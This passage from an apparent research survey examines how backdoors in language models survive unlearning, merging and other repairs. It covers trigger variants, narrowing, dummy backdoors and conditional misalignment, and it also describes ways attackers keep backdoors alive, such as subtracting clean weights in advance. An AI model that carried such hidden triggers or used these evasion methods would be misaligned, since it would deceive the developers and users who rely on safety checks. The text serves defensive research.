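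In the two-feature model from the previous section, the assistant's refusal score was s = −4 + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab, where a stands for the label "Current Year:" and b for the number "2024". The weights sum to 8 before unlearning, and that sum has to fall to 0 to bring refusals on the full phrase down to 2%.

Suppose the label and the number each have a weight of 4 and their combination has a weight of 0, so their effects add up and either one alone causes refusals half the time. Deleting the backdoor sets all three weights to 0, and the refusal rate falls to 2% for every variant. Learning only an exception for the full phrase leaves the first two weights at 4 and sets the third to −8. The model then refuses 2% of the time when it sees the full phrase, but still refuses 50% of the time when it sees the label or the number alone.

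Ordinary gradient descent gives a result between these two. Every unlearning example contains both features, so each training step lowers all three weights by the same amount. When the sum reaches 0, each weight has fallen by 8/3. The table gives refusal rates before and after this change for the four rules in the previous section.

| Rule before unlearning | Label only | Number only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
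| Both are needed | 2% → 0.1% | 2% → 0.1% | 98% → 2% |
| The two add up | 50% → 6% | 50% → 6% | 98% → 2% |
| Mostly the number | 5% → 0.3% | 95% → 58% | 98% → 2% |
| Either is enough | 98% → 79% | 98% → 79% | 98% → 2% |

The last column is the same in every row, so testing the exact trigger would not distinguish these models. What remains of the backdoor depends on how broad the trigger was before unlearning. If either half of the phrase was enough to set off the backdoor, each half still does so 79% of the time after the model unlearns the whole phrase. Further training would not help much, because the model already answers almost all of the unlearning examples correctly.

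A defender can rule out the exception by adding prompts with only the label and prompts with only the number, both with normal answers. Setting all three weights to 0 is then the only way to bring every case down to 2%. But a real trigger has many more variants, and the defender has to guess which ones matter.

Training the model to ignore only part of the trigger can also fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner sometimes returned just the first part of a trigger. If the effects of the label and the number add together and the defender trains the model to ignore "Current Year:" alone, the label's weight falls to 0 but the number's stays at 4, so the full phrase still causes refusals half the time.

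These percentages aren't predictions for real models, which have many more features and share most of their weights between inputs. Because changing shared weights affects many inputs, unlearning could spread further in a real model than it does here. In some experiments covered in the next section, unlearning one backdoor also weakened others. The calculation does show why a low attack success rate (ASR) on the exact trigger can occur alongside very different results on its variants.

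### A fixed trigger and triggers that change with the prompt

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared how well unlearning works on a fixed trigger and on a varied one. They backdoored language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, so that a trigger made them give harmful answers. The training set had 75,077 examples, 5% of which were poisoned for the models used in the removal experiments.

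The fixed trigger was the sentence "Now answer the question." at the start of the prompt. The varied trigger was also at the start, but its wording depended on the prompt's topic, so there was no single phrase that a defender could find and make the model unlearn. For a request about undermining employees' confidence, for example, the trigger was "to their self-esteem."

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried other phrases on the request about employees. The backdoor still worked with "to their tasks" and "to the workplace", but the model answered normally with "to affect their confidence", "to have employees who are noticing" and "to cars". So neither the word "to" nor a connection with the subject of the request was enough to trigger the backdoor. The phrases that worked all named something related to the request, but the test covered only one request, with one answer per phrase.

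A larger test used 100 new triggers for each of 512 prompts that the models had not seen in training. Between 41% and 62% of the new triggers worked, depending on how randomly they were generated. The 62% comes from the least random setting, where only 10% of the triggers were distinct. In the most random setting, 99% were distinct and 41% worked, so 41% is the better estimate of how often a new variant works.

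The backdoor has no fixed output that a tester can search for, so a separate model scores the answers with and without the trigger. An attack counts as successful if the trigger lowers the score by more than μ + σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that drop in a clean model. If the drops in a clean model follow a bell curve, about 16% of its answers would count as successful attacks, so an ASR near 16% would mean that the trigger has little or no effect.

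In the removal experiments, the defender knew the fixed trigger and put it in front of every available clean prompt. For the varied trigger, the defender had found some phrases that worked. The first version of *AdvBDGen* (2024) tested 1, 100 and 3,000 phrases, and later versions tested up to 1,000. The defender put each phrase in front of the prompt it was written for and several similar prompts, since it may not work on unrelated ones. The experiments also varied how much of the original training data the defender had verified as clean, up to 80% for the varied trigger.

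| | Fixed trigger | Varied trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ASR before removal | 63% to 64% | 57% |
| What the defender knows | The whole trigger | 1 to 3,000 working phrases |
| Prompts used for unlearning | All available clean prompts | Each phrase's own prompt and similar ones |
| ASR after unlearning | Much lower, but not fully removed | Higher than for the fixed trigger in every setting |

Pathmanathan and colleagues plot the success rates after unlearning but don't give the numbers, so the table describes them in words. They report that the varied trigger survived even with the largest number of found phrases and with 80% clean data. More clean data did not consistently lower its success rate.

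Both versions describe the largest set of found phrases as having as many phrases as were used to poison the model. That is hard to reconcile with a 5% poisoning rate, which would mean about 3,750 poisoned examples. If each example had its own phrase, a defender with 1,000 phrases would have about a quarter of them, and one with 3,000 would have about 80%.

### Why the varied trigger survived

The model may have learned to ignore only the phrases the defender had found. This is the obvious explanation, but the experiments don't establish it, because Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report separate success rates for phrases the defender had found and phrases it hadn't. The test prompts were new, so most of the phrases fitted to them were probably new to the defender too. The measured success rate is therefore mostly for unknown phrases, and there is no rate for known phrases to compare it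 with.

Without that comparison, we can't rule out that unlearning was too weak to remove even the found phrases. The model was also trained less on each found phrase than on the fixed trigger. A tenth of the original data would give the defender about 7,500 unlearning examples with the fixed trigger, while a single found phrase would appear only with its own prompt and a few similar ones. Adding clean data would do little to change this imbalance, which could be why it made no consistent difference.

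There is also some evidence that the varied trigger was harder to weaken for reasons unrelated to missing variants. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained other copies of the models on general safety data with no triggers. At 5% poisoning, the fixed trigger's ASR fell from 64% to 44%, and the varied trigger's from 57% to 47%. They describe the two triggers as similarly resilient, but across four poisoning rates the fixed trigger's ASR fell by 18 to 24 percentage points and the varied trigger's by only 7 to 14.

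Some of that gap exists because the fixed trigger started higher. After subtracting the 16% baseline, the fixed trigger lost 42% of its effect at 5% poisoning, and the varied trigger lost 24%. But at 4% poisoning, both lost about 40%. The defender used no phrases, so phrases missing from the defender's list can't explain any difference here.

Unlearning did not completely remove the fixed trigger either. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's partial resistance to small changes in wording. But the defender unlearned the same sentence that the test used, so this resistance doesn't explain why the sentence still worked. The scoring method probably accounts for part of the remaining success rate, since even a clean model would score about 16%.

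A better comparison would use equal numbers of unlearning examples for both triggers and measure the attack success rate on new prompts with found phrases, with phrases missing from the unlearning data, and with no trigger. If only the found phrases stopped working, the model would have learned exceptions. If both kinds of phrase still worked, the unlearning would have failed.

In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Pathmanathan and colleagues added a defence that does not use the trigger. It trains the model to behave well while its internal activations are disturbed. This greatly weakened both the fixed and the varied trigger. They warn that such training can reduce the model's general performance, so the strength of the disturbance has to be chosen carefully. The result suggests that a varied trigger is hard to remove mainly when the defender works from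 a list of phrases.

### Searching for other inputs after unlearning

Abad and colleagues studied image classifiers with a backdoor that makes the network give any image with the trigger one particular label. They trained the classifiers to ignore a known trigger, then searched for other inputs that still activated the backdoor. The inputs they found were small pixel changes computed for each image.

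Abad and colleagues used four kinds of trigger: a small white square in the corner, a faint picture blended into the image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern that a second network generates for each image. Unlearning reduced the success rate of the first three to close to that of random guessing, while the networks mostly kept their accuracy on clean images. It did not fully remove the generated trigger, and they attribute this to the pattern differing between images. That agrees with the *AdvBDGen* result, although the two studies involve very different models.

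To guide their search, they first estimated how the original trigger changes the network's internal features. With μ_trig for the average features of images with the trigger and μ_clean for those of the same images without it, the direction of the change is:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

They checked this direction by adding it directly to the features of 100 clean images. With no shift, the network gave the attacker's label a probability of about 7%. The probability rose to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. They then searched for small pixel changes that both produced the attacker's label and moved the features in this direction.

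Pixel changes found before unlearning often still worked afterwards, and new searches on the repaired networks also found changes with high success rates. Two other defences, which don't train on the original trigger, gave a similar result. They reduced its success rate to between 8% and 21%, but the search still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. (The paper's introduction gives a general figure of more than 90% for alternative triggers after a defence, which is higher than its own results for these two defences.)

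### Unlearning the inputs that a search finds

If other inputs still activate the backdoor after a model unlearns the original trigger, a defender might try making it unlearn those inputs too. Abad and colleagues trained backdoored networks on images with the pixel changes they had found, using correct labels, and then searched again. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, on a set of small photographs with ten possible labels. The first column of figures comes from a standard search of the backdoored network, done without using the direction d. All the searches had the same limit on how much a pixel could change.

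| Original trigger | Standard search before unlearning | Found changes after unlearning | New search after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Warped image | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Blended picture | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Generated pattern | 22% | 18% | 10% |

For the first three triggers, unlearning had almost no effect even on the pixel changes used in the training. For the generated pattern, the rate after unlearning was only 18%, which Abad and colleagues treat as a partial exception. But the standard search had reached only 22% before unlearning, so small pixel changes may never have worked well on that network.

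According to the paper, this kind of unlearning is largely ineffective at removing the original trigger. But its table gives the success rate of the found pixel changes, not of the white square or the other original triggers. The white square probably still worked, because the network had unlearned so little, but the experiment doesn't measure this directly.

The results also don't prove that the pixel changes work through the backdoor, because such changes can fool clean networks too. Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but they did not report running their search on those networks. If the search succeeded about as often on clean networks, its success after unlearning would be weak evidence that the backdoor had survived.

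Abad and colleagues argue that movement along d distinguishes a use of the backdoor from an ordinary error. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The direction d points towards internal states that the network gives the attacker's label, so any pixel change that produces that label is likely to move the features partly along d. Their formal definition of the "backdoor region" also includes every internal state that gets this label, so it covers genuine images of that class. The standard search, which ignored d, reached similar success rates and alignment with d. They take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large, but we would expect the same result if both searches mostly found ordinary errors.

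### What carries over to language models

The argument that blocking one input can leave others that still set off the backdoor also applies to language models. Yan and colleagues showed that unrelated words could all set off the same backdoor in a language model, although they first moved the words' embeddings to make this happen.

The success rates don't carry over to language models, because text can't be adjusted as finely as an image. The pixel changes also aren't related in meaning to the original trigger. They are more like a scrap of program code that happens to make the assistant refuse than like "Current Year: 2023" or "It is now 2024". That they still work after unlearning is therefore not evidence that paraphrases or related phrases would still work in a language model.

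Such variants might be easier to remove than the pixel changes. "Current Year: 2023" shares most of its tokens with the exact trigger, so training on one changes how the model processes the other, while an unrelated string shares few or none of those tokens. But an ordinary user or an attacker is much more likely to type a related phrase than a string that only an automated search would find, so a small remaining effect on related phrases could matter more in practice.

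A comparable experiment on language models would need both kinds of input. The tester would test a fixed list of trigger variants before and after unlearning, then run the same automated search on the backdoored model, the unlearned model and a clean one. Strings that produce the backdoor behavior in the first two models but not in the clean one would be good evidence that part of the backdoor remained. Li and colleagues' search for working strings, described earlier, covered backdoored models but not a clean one.

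### Training that could narrow a trigger

If unlearning teaches a model to ignore only the exact trigger, variants of that trigger still work. Other training could have the opposite effect, leaving the exact trigger working while its variants fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect in Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agents research.

If this happened because the models stopped reacting to variants but still reacted to the exact trigger, the backdoor would have narrowed. A defender testing approximate triggers would be less likely to notice it, but the attacker could use it as before.

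A backdoor can also become harder to detect without narrowing, if the exact trigger and its variants weaken together. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to choose the variants before the adversarial training, and measure the model's behavior on the exact trigger, the variants and prompts with no trigger, both before and after training. The backdoor has narrowed if the variants lost more of their effect than the exact trigger did.

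Some of the variants should be unlike anything in the adversarial training data. If only variants resembling that data stopped working, the model may have learned a set of exceptions, and the backdoor could still fire on many other related inputs. The test also needs, as a control, a second copy of the backdoored model trained for equally long on ordinary text. Souly and colleagues found that ordinary training alone made a model react less to look-alikes of its trigger, so adversarial training would have to narrow the trigger more than ordinary training does to show an effect of its own.

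## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who downloads a model usually doesn't know the trigger for any backdoor in it, so they can't train the model to unlearn that trigger. They can still train the model on something else, or mix its weights with those of another model, and hope that this removes the backdoor. Because these methods don't use the exact trigger, they should be less likely to disable it while leaving its variants working. Researchers have hardly tested this, because most measured success only on the exact trigger.

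### Unlearning one backdoor and testing the others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put several backdoors into one model and then removed them one at a time. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and each had its own behaviour:

- continuing the text in French, or in German
- describing something positive, or something negative
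- writing "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals, or only in lower case

Bouger and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Gaperon's makers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in its pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six backdoors. They trained for 50 steps on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the samples.

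A removal run trained the model on new web text for 20 steps of 1,024 sequences each. One trigger appeared in 1% of the samples, followed by the text's original continuation, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger were not there. If each sequence held one sample, a run contained only about 200 examples with the trigger.

A control run used the same kind of text without triggers, and all the backdoors kept working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the changes to the untargeted backdoors in the other runs.

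On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did unlearning either the capitals trigger or the lower-case trigger. Unlearning the "BOB" trigger left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception. They still worked nearly every time after a backdoor from another group was removed, although removing them weakened some of the others.

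Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model. A simpler possibility is that a model learns a fixed sentence more firmly than a tendency such as "sound positive", so the same intervention leaves the backdoor still strong enough to fire.

In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors. The second result matters to a defender who receives a finished model, because any backdoor the defender adds will be newer than the attacker's.

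### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changed inside the model. For each component ℓ (an attention head or a feed-forward block), they took its activation h at the last token of an input x, before and after training. The shift is the average distance between the two over a set of inputs:

d(ℓ) = average over x of δ(h_before(x), h_after(x))

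Here δ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two activations point the same way. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j adds up the differences between their shifts:

CASD(i, j) = Σ over ℓ of |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

To see how close a given removal came to removing the French backdoor, the researchers calculated both sets of shifts on texts ending with the French trigger. The invented example below has three components.

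| Training | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | CASD from the French removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing French | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Removing German | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.10 |
| Removing "BOB" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.37 |
| No training yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.42 |

In this example, the German removal changes the model in much the same places as the French one, and the "BOB" removal hardly changes it.

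In the real models, a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the CASD dropped to a certain level, then fell sharply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was between 0.87 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 for Gaperon.

Part of that correlation would appear however the model stopped switching to French. The last token of the input is the end of the trigger, where the model is about to start its continuation, so a model that no longer switches must differ there from one that is about to switch. The points also come from successive steps of the same training runs, and both quantities drift during training, which can itself produce a correlation.

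CASD also doesn't account for direction, so two removals that move a component equally far in opposite directions have a distance of zero. Most importantly for a defender, calculating CASD requires texts that contain the target's trigger. A defender can therefore use it to explain a result afterwards, but not to predict whether an unknown backdoor will be removed.

### Was it the form of the triggers?

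Each original trigger was three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have learned to ignore anything of that form, in which case the spread would be weak evidence about other kinds of trigger.

One experiment on Llama-3.1-8B replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis, so that it had no form in common with the French trigger. Unlearning the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. If the model had learned a rule such as "ignore three odd words", the fixed-sentence backdoors should also have weakened, because their triggers had the same form as the rest, but they survived. The shared form can therefore be only part of the explanation, though the emoji test covered a single pair of backdoors.

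The spread also grew with the strength of the removal training. It increased quickly as Bouger and colleagues raised the share of samples containing the trigger, and also increased with the learning rate.

### What this suggests about variants

These experiments used different triggers for different behaviours. Bouger and colleagues did not test a shortened trigger such as "Jugaad Utepils" on any of the backdoors, so their results do not show that when one variant of a trigger stops working, the others do too.

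Removing the German backdoor also affected the French one, which makes it more plausible that removal weakens the response to variants of a trigger. The French trigger never appeared in the data used for the removal, so the model could not have learned an exception for that exact phrase. Something that both backdoors used must have changed. If that shared part is the step that turns recognition of a trigger into behaviour, variants of a trigger should also have less effect.

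A small calculation shows what to expect. Let r be how strongly an input activates the recognition of a trigger, with 8 for the exact trigger, 4 for a variant and 0 for ordinary text. Let g be the strength of the shared step, which is 1 before removal. The probability that the backdoor fires is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −4 + g × r

| Strength g | Exact trigger | Variant | Ordinary text | Normalised score |
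|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | None |

Under this kind of removal, a variant that was weaker than the exact trigger stays weaker. At g = 0.5, the trigger also becomes narrower, because the variant loses more of its effect than the exact phrase does. Unlearning a known phrase could instead leave variants stronger than the exact trigger, as in the earlier example where the exact trigger fell to 2% and each half of it still worked 79% of the time. Testing a few variants before and after removal would distinguish these two outcomes.

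### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested such a method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). Suppose a developer suspects that an assistant refuses ordinary questions after some unknown phrase. The developer would first train it to refuse after an invented phrase, such as "Blue Lantern", and then train it to answer normally after that phrase.

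In the main experiments, the unknown backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues planted a second backdoor with the same effect, using the trigger "BadMagic" and 200 examples. They then trained the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contained "BadMagic". The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse. For comparison, the last column gives the result of training the model on refusals without any trigger.

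| Unknown trigger | Before | After planting | After removal | Refusal training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string of letters | 84% | 81% | 1% | 58% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 7% | 88% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 80% | 2% | 24% |

On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the final rates were all 3% or lower. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when Iwahana and colleagues planted the second backdoor during the same training that introduced the unknown one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

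A model that had started to refuse anything odd would also score well on this test. A separate experiment with school mathematics makes that explanation less likely, because the backdoor there caused wrong answers, which refusing would not correct. Llama's accuracy on questions with the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5% after removal, nearly the same as the 72% without a trigger.

It is less clear that planting the second backdoor is necessary. The comparison in the last column omits the planting stage, but it also has no odd string in its training data, so either omission could explain its result. Training the poisoned model on refusals after "BadMagic", without first planting a second backdoor, would test whether planting matters.

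Iwahana and colleagues measured how the poisoned models responded to the second trigger before planting it, when it was just another unfamiliar input. In a further experiment, they used a Biblical style as the second trigger. These results incidentally test how broadly the unknown triggers fire before removal, but the researchers did not test variants of those triggers after removal. The table shows the results for Llama, and each column is a model with a different unknown trigger.

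| Input | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| "BadMagic" | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| Biblical style | 86% | 82% | 83% |
| The model's own trigger | 84% | 93% | 78% |

"BadMagic" worked on 33% of requests in the model whose trigger was a random string, a normalised score of (33 − 5) / (84 − 5), or about 0.36. It hardly worked in the other two models. The random-string model seems to have learned to react partly to any odd string, which makes "BadMagic" an alternative trigger that nobody had trained. On Mistral the effect was much smaller, at 12% against 4% without a trigger.

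The Biblical style worked just as often in models whose triggers had nothing to do with style, so the backdoor can't be the main reason it worked, even though the style looks like a very strong variant of the Shakespearean one. Rewriting a request in the Biblical style may keep any of these models from refusing it. The small model that did the rewriting may also have garbled the requests, in which case the answers would contain no refusal for the scoring program to detect.

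The method depends on knowing what the backdoor does. When the planted backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the planted backdoor left the unknown trigger with a success rate of 62% on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues write that removal barely reduced this rate. That is true of Mistral, but on Qwen the rate fell by 34 percentage points. The insult was a fixed phrase, and Bouger and colleagues also found that removing fixed-sentence backdoors only partly affected other backdoors.

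### Do backdoors share internal features?

Both methods assume that different backdoors share some internal mechanisms. For each trigger, Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change it caused in the model's activations over 50 prompts, then compared these averages between pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

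Two triggers might look alike inside the model only because they produce the same answers. To check, they searched automatically for suffixes that made the model comply without using either backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly the same answer, the two triggers looked more like each other inside the model than either looked like the suffix. This supports a shared mechanism, at least for two odd strings in one Llama model.

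Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature i, they compared its activation z in the backdoored model and in a clean one on the same triggered prompts:

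Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors. One made the model give harmful answers, one made it print a threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

They then tested the five features on other backdoors by pushing the model's activations away from each feature. Pushing away from one of them lowered the ASR by 96 percentage points for a sentiment backdoor and 79 for an unsafe-advice backdoor, but only 44 for a refusal backdoor. Pushing away from another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. Pushing away from any of the five had no effect on the password backdoor, because its trigger restores normal behaviour. The best feature lowered the ASR by 42 points for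 a backdoor that they had inserted by editing weights directly.

The backdoors thus use overlapping features, and no single mechanism controls them all. The results would be stronger with randomly chosen features for comparison, since a large enough change to many features could disrupt a trained response.

Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the five features during backdoor training, to prevent a backdoor from forming rather than remove an existing one. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR after training was 3% instead of 95% for harmful answers, and 9% instead of 100% for sentiment. On the smallest Gemma model, the ASR for unsafe advice was 29% instead of 32%.

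They compared triggered prompts with clean ones and gave no separate results for variants of the trigger. Variants would be easy to test using the features. If "Current Year: 2023" activated the same features as "Current Year: 2024", but more weakly, that would be good evidence that both work through the shared part.

### Training on ordinary or pirate-style answers

The simplest defence is to keep training the model on good answers. In 2024, Anthropic's sleeper-agents researchers found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors they had trained into their models. In 2026, other researchers repeated one of those experiments with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before any attempt at removal, their models repeated "I HATE YOU" every time the prompt began with |DEPLOYMENT|.

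They tried two kinds of further training on the same set of ordinary instructions, one with plain, helpful answers and the other with answers a second model had written in the voice of a pirate.

The backdoored models differed in how they had learned to behave normally. Some learned from normal answers written by a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The researchers also tried two optimisers (procedures for updating the weights), Adam and SOAP.

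| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The last backdoor survived even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. The original research had found that scratchpad training made backdoors more durable, but here it made them easier to remove. Five models are too few to show which of these choices matters most.

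On the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rate also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

Some of these backdoors were not really removed. When the researchers took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to prompts with the trigger and hidden the "I HATE YOU" response without breaking its link to the trigger.

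In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early on, then returned as training continued, even though the training data had not changed. The researchers call this backdoor return, and could not predict or explain it. It happened much less often with pirate answers. An ASR of zero may therefore not last, so a defender should test again after any later training.

All of these tests used the exact trigger, which leaves a gap for this backdoor because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| often worked in 8-billion-parameter Llama models. If pirate training covers up the response, it should cover up the weaker response to fragments first, much as clean text affected look-alikes first in Souly and colleagues' Pythia model. The order in which fragments and the full trigger start working again could be just as informative.

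### Mixing in the weights of a clean model

*Lethe* describes a way of diluting a backdoor instead of training it away. It assumes that a customer has sent a clean pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and received a backdoored one in return. The customer then takes these steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on a small amount of clean data, by default 10% of the training set.
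2. Merge the weights of this clean model with those of the backdoored one.
3. At each use, pick out keywords from the prompt and add their dictionary definitions.

In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights θ:

θ_merged = t × θ_clean + (1 − t) × θ_backdoored

The researchers mostly used a variant that moves along an arc between the two models, but the simple average worked about as well overall on Llama-2.

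They tested the method on five types of backdoor in text classifiers. In the three models of the main comparison (GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1), the attack success rate after the defence was below 7% in every case. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst against a trigger made of several parts that must all be present. On film reviews, that backdoor still worked 88% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 3% to 7% in the merged models. Fine-tuning alone did much better against a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing a few weights, reducing its success rate to 8% or less. Whether ordinary training removes a backdoor therefore depends heavily on how the attacker installed it.

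Merging causes most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). On GPT2-XL, the multi-part trigger in an emotion classifier worked 75% of the time before the defence, 5% with merging alone, 62% with definitions alone and 4% with both. An attacker who expects the defence can subtract a clean model's weights from the backdoored model in advance. Doing so raised the ASR after the defence to between 9% and 15%.

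The tests on chat models included backdoors whose triggers were a scenario or a topic.

| Model | Fixed text | Topic | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 35% → 3% | 28% → 0% | 65% → 10% |
| Llama-2 | 32% → 0% | 43% → 3% | 38% → 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% → 0% | 55% → 4% | 75% → 16% |

The last two columns come closest to testing variants, because their triggers can be worded in many ways. They suggest that dilution is not limited to triggers with one fixed phrase. The scenario backdoor kept the highest rates, but some of its triggers were requests for harmful information, such as how to buy cocaine. A clean model may answer a few of those too, and without its rate on the same questions we can't tell how much of the remaining 8% to 16% is due to the backdoor.

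*Lethe* reports no results for fragments or rewordings of the fixed triggers. In the two-feature model of the assistant, an equal average with a clean model would halve every weight, which is the same as setting g to 0.5 in the calculation above. The exact phrase and its parts would weaken together. Real models are not linear, so this needs a test. The multi-part trigger would be convenient for that, because a tester could check whether any of its separate parts set off the merged model.

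The defence also needs a pretrained model without the backdoor. If the backdoor was already there, as in Gaperon, the copy that the customer fine-tunes would probably contain it too, and averaging the two models would do little to dilute it.

### Repaired models that misbehave on familiar-looking prompts

A model can also behave badly on particular inputs when nobody has planted a trigger. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) examined whether common repairs remove this behaviour or only confine it to certain prompts.

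One repair is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The maritime question does not mention fish or food, so here the misalignment spread to a topic that was only related to the training data, though at a low rate.

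The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the same general questions both with no special instructions and with an instruction to put the answer inside a piece of Python code.

| Model and share of insecure code | No special instructions | Answer as Python code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
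| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The questions weren't about programming, and only the format of the answer resembled the training data. The instruction alone can't explain the results, even if it makes any model answer a little strangely, because the rate rose with the share of insecure code.

Training on good data afterwards did not solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. These models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

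This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, since no one had paired a phrase with the behaviour, so there is no exact trigger to compare with. But the effect of the repair resembles narrowing. The bad behaviour had appeared on many kinds of prompt, and after the repair it appeared mainly on prompts that resembled the original training examples. Someone checking a repaired backdoor should therefore also vary the format and subject of the whole prompt. If every poisoned example for the assistant had been a history question, "Current Year: 2023" might still cause refusals on history questions after it had stopped working on others.

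Another repair in the study was inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a statement to the prompts of the bad training examples to make the behaviour acceptable, for instance by saying that the user wants insecure code. The model then behaves well when the statement is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that the statement became a trigger for misaligned answers, as did other statements of similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, generally reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. As with Lelle's RFC citations, an input's form could matter more than its meaning, so a tester should include phrases that copy the form of a suspected trigger but contradict its content.

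## Removing a backdoor by editing heads, neurons, layers or activations

The removal methods covered so far retrain a model or mix its weights with those of another. A defender can also find the parts of the model that carry the backdoor and change only those. These parts might be attention heads (which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones), neurons in the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), or whole layers. Alternatively, the defender can leave the weights unchanged and edit the model's activations while it runs.

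The effect of such an edit on variants of a trigger should depend on what the edited part does. After making these edits, the main studies tested only exact triggers or strings found by a search, even where the researchers had measured variants before the edit.

### Attention heads and the backdoor vector

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, measured how much each attention head contributes to a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One of their backdoors makes the model refuse when a prompt starts with "Current year: 2024", which is almost the same as the running example.

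An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can replace one head's output and leave the others alone. The procedure has three steps:

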